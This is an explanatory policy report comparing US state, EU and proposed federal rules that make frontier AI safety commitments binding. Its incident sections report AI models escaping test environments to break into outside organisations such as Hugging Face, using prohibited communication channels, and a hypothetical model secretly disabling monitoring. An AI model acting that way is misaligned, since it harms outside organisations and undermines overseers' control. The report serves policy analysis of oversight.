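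Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They must explain the nature of each omission as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. In undertaking VII, companies promise to give trusted parties such as home governments more detail than the public gets, but SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services a right to demand the full version.

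### Which incidents count

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone without permission gets into a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes a copy, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
3. "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
4. Deception, where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

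Every category of reportable incident except deception requires that harm has already happened. If spies stole a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would have no incident to report under SB 53. The Assembly committee notes that lawmakers deliberately narrowed some categories in this way. The law's whistleblower chapter uses a broader definition, which also covers theft of weights that leads to damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not change what the company must report.

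The exemption for testing applies only to deception, and only in a test designed to bring it out. This makes sense because developers would otherwise have to report tests that succeeded in getting a model to deceive them. If a model secretly disabled the developer's monitoring during an ordinary hacking test, the exemption would not apply, and the developer would have to report the event if the deception also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

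The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was serious but might not fit any of these categories, since no deaths or injuries were reported. It would be reportable under the deception clause only if the model had deceived OpenAI, rather than just broken through its defences, and the episode had shown a materially increased catastrophic risk.

When an incident does qualify, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. The office keeps individual reports confidential, but from January 2027 it must give the governor and legislature an anonymised summary each year. In their review of SB 53's first year, Singer and colleagues write that California still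 has to make improvements, including getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

### Protection for employees who report

A company's own safety staff are often the only people who can tell whether it ignored a test result. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from doing so.

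The same protection covers reports of SB 53 violations. Failing to follow the framework is a violation, so an employee can report that the company released a model in breach of its own threshold even if the model has harmed nobody. If the employee sues over a dismissal and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

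Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the reporting employee monthly updates on any investigation, and inform officers and directors every quarter. But lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protections. Employees without a safety role must rely on California's general whistleblower law, and the new chapter does not cover disclosures to journalists.

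### The penalty for breaking a framework

A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the severity, under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (reproduced on the legal website Public.Law). The same maximum applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and misleading statements. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

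This clause gives legal force to promises that the Seoul commitments left to the companies. If OpenAI confirmed that a model had reached the Critical level in its framework and kept developing it without the safeguards the framework requires, California could seek a penalty, even if the model was never released to the public.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, and SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. If releasing a model above a threshold is a single violation, $1 million is too little to affect a decision worth $100 million. If each day on the market is a separate violation, the maximum would reach $365 million in a year, but the Attorney General would have to persuade a court to read the law that way. The clause provides only for a financial penalty and gives no power to stop a release.

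### What New York and Illinois do differently

New York's legislature also began with a stricter text. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the RAISE Act's two main duties as a bill were to publish a safety protocol and to put "appropriate" safeguards in place against "unreasonable" risks of disaster. The Carnegie Endowment reported that the original version would also have barred some risky releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York into line with California. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the original article and replaces it with one that omits the bar on risky releases.

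The main differences between the three laws are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Responsible office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General |
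| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |

The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois also start earlier than California's 15-day deadline. They can begin once a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California's begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company may argue that the 15 days had not started because it was still investigating.

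New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California requires only a description of the company's approach. The Attorney General might be able to use those two words to challenge a framework that covers every topic in vague terms. New York's office can also write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. Large developers pay the office's running costs, so it does not have to depend entirely on the state budget.

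New York and Illinois both prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, major owners and contacts. Neither law lets the office that receives the statement refuse it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

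Illinois's requirements take effect in stages, and sources disagree on the dates. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a 2028 start only for the framework and the annual independent audit, although the National Law Review gives the same date for incident reports, transparency reports and whistleblower rules. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, dates the whistleblower rules to 2027. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an annual independent audit. Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law, so employees who report a violation in good faith are protected even if they do not work on safety.

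Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three laws to work as a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their most advanced models in all three states. Similar bills exist in Michigan and Massachusetts, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on publishing and implementing safety frameworks. Once Illinois's framework duty begins, a company that breaks its framework could be penalized in all three states, for up to $3 million in total if each state treats the breach as a single first violation.

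### The Seoul commitments compared with the state laws

The next table compares each Seoul undertaking with its nearest counterpart in state law. An entry applies to all three laws unless it names a state.

| Undertaking | Nearest legal duty | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Describe how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, and summarise its assessments at release | A specific duty to test before or during training |
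| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities | A duty to state how much risk is intolerable |
| III. Explain safeguards and the security of weights | Describe both, and put the framework into practice | Any minimum level of protection |
| IV. Act when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, neither develop nor deploy it | Describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | The promise not to develop or deploy |
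| V. Keep improving | Review the framework every year and update it "as appropriate" | A duty to make it stronger |
| VI. Keep to I–V and assign roles and resources | Follow the framework, and describe internal governance | A minimum level of staff or resources |
| VII. Inform the public, and give trusted parties more detail | Publish the framework and transparency reports, and send the state summaries of internal risks | A general duty to give the state the omitted details |
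| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders, if any | Describe the use of third parties and report their involvement; in Illinois, also have an annual audit from 2028 | In SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a duty to use outsiders at all |

The state laws strengthen undertaking VI the most. In Seoul, the companies promised to keep to their own commitments, and now a large developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its framework. The laws also make undertaking VII much firmer, because a company must now publish something.

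Undertaking IV legally binds a company only if the company writes it into its framework. In Version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic promises to consider a pause, so a state could penalise it for failing to consider one but not for deciding against one. OpenAI's framework allows it to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model, and OpenAI would not break the law by following that exception as written.

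In the opening findings of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the legislatures acknowledge that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but neither law requires it. A state attorney general can therefore use these laws against a company that breaks its framework, but not against one that follows a reckless framework and is honest about it.

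### Attempts to strengthen SB 53

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had warned a year earlier could become the "CEQA of AI innovation". Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted developers to be required to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection throughout development against models that bypass a company's internal security controls.

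This proposal closely matches OpenAI's own failure a month earlier, when its unmonitored model broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 contains no specific duty to monitor a model during a test. The change would extend the law further into development, where undertaking IV also applies. But a duty to monitor would not require a developer to stop if the monitoring revealed a danger it could not control.

Newsom acted on 18 September. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, noted that he had vetoed tougher rules two years before. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI, and AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols. It speeds up two laws, signed earlier that month, on independent verifiers and auditors. It also gave experts two months to recommend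 ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch* (2026) lists four possible changes:

- placing an independent verification organisation inside each frontier company for regular audits and evaluations;
- having such an organisation verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments against standards it considers adequate;
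- advancing a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works;
- adding loss-of-control events such as the Hugging Face attack to the definition of a critical safety incident.

The last proposal suggests the state doubts whether the present definition covers the Hugging Face attack. The kill switch would bring back something like the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. Verification against an outside standard could matter most for the Seoul commitments, because a company would no longer be the only judge of whether its framework was good enough. The company might have to replace "a significant increase in risk" with a threshold that someone else could test. But none of the four proposals would by itself forbid a company from developing or releasing a model.

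On 18 November, two months after the order, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in California. It would mostly be up to the legislature to turn such steps into duties under SB 53. The only regulations that the law expressly lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt are ones accepting equivalent federal rules for incident reporting, whereas New York's office has a general power to make rules under the RAISE Act.

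## How does the European Union make the same promises enforceable?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, regardless of what the developers have promised in their own frameworks. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how a developer can meet that duty, and its chapter on safety and security covers most of what companies promised in Seoul. The European Commission, the Union's executive arm, has had the power to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. By December it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their models, but it had not opened formal proceedings against either company.

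### The duties in the AI Act

The Act calls a company that puts a model on the European market a provider. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so the heavier duties can also apply to a start-up with few customers.

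Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). A simple majority of them can issue a warning, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission may adjust the compute threshold without a new law, whereas only the legislature can change California's.

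Once a model is in this class, Article 55 gives its provider four further duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware that holds it against attack.

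Article 55 does not mention the provider's own framework. It requires the provider to mitigate the risk, so the Commission could act against a provider that openly follows a reckless framework, which California cannot do under SB 53. Providers also have less incentive to write vague promises, since promising less does not release them from the duty.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

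### Following one model through the Code

Article 55 is short and leaves unclear what counts as mitigation. The Code's Safety and Security chapter spells this out in ten commitments. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups of independent experts that drafted it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code helps to demonstrate compliance but is not "conclusive evidence" of it.

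The table compares each step with its nearest Seoul undertaking.

| Step in the Code | Seoul undertaking | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Write a framework | VI, and the promise to publish one | It must be state of the art, and the AI Office gets an unredacted copy |
| Identify risks | I | Four risks that every signatory must cover, and a process for finding others |
| Evaluate the model | I | Tests throughout the model's life, with a full assessment before release |
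| Set risk tiers | II | Measurable tiers, including one that the model has not reached |
| Apply safeguards | III | Protection that holds up against people trying to break it |
| Decide whether to go ahead | IV | The decision also covers use inside the company |
| Report to the AI Office | VII | A full report on each model, normally by its release |
| Bring in outside evaluators | VIII | Outside testing is the normal rule |
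| Report serious incidents | None | Deadlines from two to 15 days |

Suppose a developer starts a training run that will take 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives the framework within five business days of the confirmation, so it may have only about a week to read the framework before the model is released.

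The framework must explain who in the company is responsible for each risk and whether outsiders, such as governments, influence the decision to go ahead with a model. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must state its assumptions. This gives the AI Office some warning of a dangerous model before the company trains it.

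Next, the developer identifies the risks. The Code specifies four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation (summarised in Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Cohere left autonomy risks out of its framework, but under the Code it would have to include loss of control. The developer must also follow a structured process to look for other systemic risks. None of the twelve companies that SaferAI scored in 2025 had committed to doing this. The developer then writes scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm.

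Developers run lighter evaluations during development, at trigger points they have defined in advance, such as reaching a certain amount of training compute or giving access to a wider group of users. Under an appendix, testers should elicit at least as much capability from the model as likely misusers could. Developers run a full assessment before release and repeat it after significant changes.

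In this developer's tests, the model takes over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The Code requires measurable tiers based on capabilities, so a promise not to release a model that does this "reliably" would not be enough. Suppose the developer has set a tier at a success rate of 20 percent. Ten attempts cannot show that the true rate is below that. The Code also requires a safety margin for uncertainty in the tests, so a developer that took the margin seriously would treat the model as above the tier.

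The imaginary developer's safeguards must then make the remaining risk acceptable. Its filters stop only some attacks, so they would probably not meet this requirement. Measure 4.2 lets a signatory continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, the signatory must strengthen the safeguards and reassess the model, or restrict or withhold it. This is very close to undertaking IV, but the word "use" makes clear that the measure also covers use by a company's own staff.

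The developer should give the AI Office a model report by the time the model is released. The developer uses the report to justify its decision to go ahead and to describe conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, much as in a safety case. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version by the release.

Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model for each systemic risk. The Code exempts models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, and developers that search properly but find nobody qualified. With few testers available, companies might use the second exception often. A company that used no outsiders could comply with Undertaking VIII by saying so, but under the Code it has to show why it could not use them.

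After release, the developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Code requires a report of a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt, while California requires a report on stolen weights only if someone has died or been injured. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for companies to stay silent.

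However, the Code requires less public disclosure than the Seoul commitments. Signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A company could therefore satisfy the AI Office with documents that outside researchers never see, which would make comparisons such as SaferAI's impossible.

Companies can still change their frameworks, but they must record what they changed and why, and show the AI Office the new version within five business days. California gives companies 30 days to publish a change. A European signatory that raised a threshold just before releasing a model would also have to show that the weaker framework was still state of the art.

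### Who signed, and what the others must show

In August 2025, the Commission's first list of companies that had signed the whole Code included eight of the twenty Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The other ten Seoul signatories, including Samsung, Naver and the three Chinese companies, were not on the list.

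Mistral had never published the framework it promised in Seoul. By signing the Code, it agreed to write one for any model with systemic risk and give it to the AI Office, though not necessarily to publish it.

Meta still has every duty in Article 55. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a provider that does not sign the Code must demonstrate equivalent compliance another way. In its guidance, the Commission suggests comparing the company's own measures with the Code and explaining the gaps. Meta could submit its framework, for example, but it would also have to explain what it does in place of the Code's outside evaluations. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

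Signing the voluntary Code does not protect a company that breaks it. The Commission cannot fine a signatory for the breach itself, but it can use the breach as evidence that the company failed to mitigate a systemic risk under Article 55. If the imaginary developer released its model despite the leaky filters, the Commission could build its case mainly on the developer's own risk tier and test results. If the developer had signed nothing, the Commission would have to show from scratch what adequate mitigation required.

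### What the Commission can do

The Commission's powers escalate from requesting information to ordering a model off the market. Under Article 91, it can require documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if that information is not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to reduce risks, restrict access to the model, or withdraw or recall it.

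Evaluations could go much deeper than companies have usually allowed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists the kinds of access it can demand:

- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- tools to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is using it;
- any level of access that the provider's own employees have.

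The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so the provider cannot watch the tests and prepare for them. A Commission evaluator could therefore demand the deep internal access that METR lacked when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate models. It must consider any contracts they have had with any provider during at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. This matters because some developers pay the outsiders who test their models. The rule could also make it harder to appoint experienced testers, many of whom have worked for developers.

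The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, giving false or incomplete information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring an order. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it has five years from the conduct to impose the fine.

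Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, including a ban on putting the model on the market, before it opens proceedings. To do so, it needs only a prima facie finding, meaning evidence that on first examination points to an infringement.

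If a company wrongly decided that its safeguards were enough, the Commission could keep the model out of the European market. This power comes closer to enforcing undertaking IV than anything in the three American state laws. But undertaking IV applies to development everywhere, and such an order would only restrict sales in Europe. The procedural rules do not mention halting a training run, and a developer could keep using the model at its headquarters in California.

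### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers before the Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training material nor taken part in informal talks about compliance.

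Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but included additional questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

In September the Commission linked its questions to the summer's incidents. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise, reported that officials had raised cases in which OpenAI models used websites or communication channels that internal rules prohibited. A Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so it would not have to rely on the companies' accounts.

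On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped human control, whether people could still monitor newer models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the Hugging Face break-in and a second incident, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) adds in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. One of the Office's questions was whether the companies ran models in environments that the models could not break out of.

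In November, the Commission went on to ask how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the Union, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore used its mildest power. It had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no order to restrict a model and no fine for a breach of Article 55.

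### Does the Act apply to a model still in testing?

OpenAI's best defence may be that its model was unreleased when it broke into Hugging Face. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' tests.

The wording supports them, but other parts of the Act suggest the opposite. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may arise from a model's development. Article 52 can require a company to give notification as soon as it knows that a training run will pass the threshold, before it has a finished model to sell. These duties would make little sense if the Act did not apply to models before release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

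The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan for its agent to leave the test environment. A court might therefore be unconvinced that the agent's attack on a real company's servers counts as such testing.

The Commission's case would be easier if the company later released the model that had escaped, or a close successor. The company would then have to carry out a full risk assessment, and one that ignored a known break-in would be hard to defend. The lawyers' objection is much stronger for a model that is never released. If a court accepted it, the Commission could do little about signatories that broke their promise in the Code to control risks during development.

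### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how likely a catastrophe may be before a provider must withhold a model. Each provider proposes its own risk tiers and acceptance criteria. One provider might set its limit for network attacks at a 20 percent success rate and another at 50 percent, just as companies could choose different thresholds under undertaking II.

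The drafters addressed this by requiring a company to justify its choice to a regulator. Its framework must be state of the art, which lets the AI Office compare it with what other developers do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the measures in the Code's third draft with what leading companies already did voluntarily. If the Office read "state of the art" as the best existing practice on each point, it could demand a great deal, because in SaferAI's scoring a company that copied every leading practice would have done far better than any of the twelve companies it scored.

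Comparing a company with the state of the art works well if it falls far behind its rivals. It works less well if they all accept too much risk, because the state of the art is then too low. The Commission could still argue that a shared standard failed to mitigate systemic risk, since following the Code does not prove compliance. But the company's own judgment stands until the Commission says what level of risk it considers acceptable and defends that level in court, using tests with wide margins of error.

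### Can the AI Office check what companies tell it?

The second common criticism is that the AI Office has too few people. Before its enforcement powers began, the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The figures come from a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. She also said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency provides support.

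Forty specialists may be enough to supervise the few companies with systemic-risk models if those companies cooperate. With ten such companies, the unit would have about four people for each, who would struggle to read a long model report, repeat its most important tests and investigate an incident within the same few weeks. The Scientific Panel and outside experts can help, though most of the panel's members have other jobs in universities.

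Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected in an open letter to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they asked the Union to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. Verifying compute use matters because a provider that understated it could avoid notifying the Commission. The signatories also urged the Commission to use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

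The Commission's planned test environments would meet part of this request, and its right to inspect weights and internal systems would let it check many claims directly. Acting quickly is harder. If formal proceedings open in January 2027, that will be more than four months after the first requests for information. AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles in about that time. The Commission can order interim measures before proceedings open, but it would need evidence of an infringement within days, and so far it has relied mainly on documents from the companies.

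## What is the US Congress considering, and would it override state laws?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law making the Seoul commitments binding. Members had introduced three bills that would let the federal government stop or delay a dangerous model. Two other proposals were unpublished drafts. Both drafts and the most detailed bill would override at least some state AI laws.

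| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Legal form | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July; one sponsor is rewriting it | Duty to follow the framework, with minimum content | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced 23 July | Duty to keep a working shutdown control | The Department of Homeland Security, after an incident |
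| American AI Security Act | Introduced 10 November | Government review before release, close to a licence | The National Security Agency (NSA), through its recommendations |
| Senate draft | Unpublished; talks stalled in September | Duty of care | The federal government, subject to challenge in court |
| Anthropic's draft | Private; shared with members of Congress | Duties to test, publish and admit outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

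### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that covered research funding, cybersecurity and teacher training as well as rules for frontier models. They split it up because a single bill of that breadth could have gone to eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, and the rules for frontier models became the separate FRONTIER Act.

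The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duties for developers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. If it has also earned over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years, it must publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an annual outside audit of its compliance. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. The spending test would cover some well-funded start-ups that fall below SB 53's revenue threshold.

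A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. The Under Secretary could use these requirements to reject a framework that covers every topic but only vaguely, though the bill does not specify how strict they must be.

A company that breaks its framework could face a penalty of $1 million per violation, as in California, but the federal proposal expressly counts each day as a separate violation. The US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in, could also ask a court to order compliance. If a company's framework still required it to hold back a model, a judge could order it to do so.

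The bill also closes two gaps in SB 53. The bill counts theft of model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available, which covers some attacks that humans direct.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed verifiers would ask whether a company has reduced a model's risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. A developer that expected its model to speed up medical research could therefore justify a greater chance of disaster. This differs from undertaking IV, under which a risk above the company's threshold is intolerable however useful the model is.

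### How Commerce could halt a model

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers development and internal use as well as release, so it matches the scope of undertaking IV. It would work in four steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close. The order lasts 45 days at most.
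2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. Commerce must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The Secretary may then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

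The Secretary must issue the final order while the provisional one is still in force. If the company requests a hearing on the tenth day and Commerce takes the full 30 days to decide, the Secretary has five days left to issue it. Officials would have about six weeks to build a case, which is less time than the novices spent in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. A company that defied an order would risk a penalty of $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

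The bill sets the same scale of harm for a catastrophic risk as SB 53. The imaginary developer's model took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, but that result does not establish a risk that large. Commerce would need evidence that the model could do the same to, for example, a hospital system or a power grid.

The word "imminent" could also cause a dispute. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Read literally, that definition covers a model that already has a dangerous ability, because the risk is present even if no attack is near. Commerce could then act as a precaution. A company would argue that the disaster itself must be near, which would require Commerce to wait until it saw one coming.

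Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An order like the one that suspended Fable 5 would be unenforceable under the bill if it were based mainly on catastrophic risk, though Commerce might be able to cite another national security reason.

### Other proposals for stopping a model

Anthropic's draft bill would give the government less freedom to act. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency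 could suspend the model.

In Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a company spokesperson said the proposal lets the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". The government would have to go to a judge first, which protects companies from arbitrary or politically motivated orders. Anthropic has reason to want that protection after the suspension of Fable 5. But the model would stay in use until the judge ruled, whereas the FRONTIER Act would take it out of use before the company argued its case.

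The American AI Security Act would require developers to submit models to the government before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but it could release the model without them if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews. The deadline keeps the government from delaying a model indefinitely, but if an understaffed agency missed it, the developer could release a dangerous model.

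Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not apply to it.

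In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a duty of care. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. Unlike the state laws, such a duty could be enforced against a company that follows a reckless framework. But a duty to design products with a goal may be weaker than a duty to take reasonable care, because a company could comply by showing that it tried.

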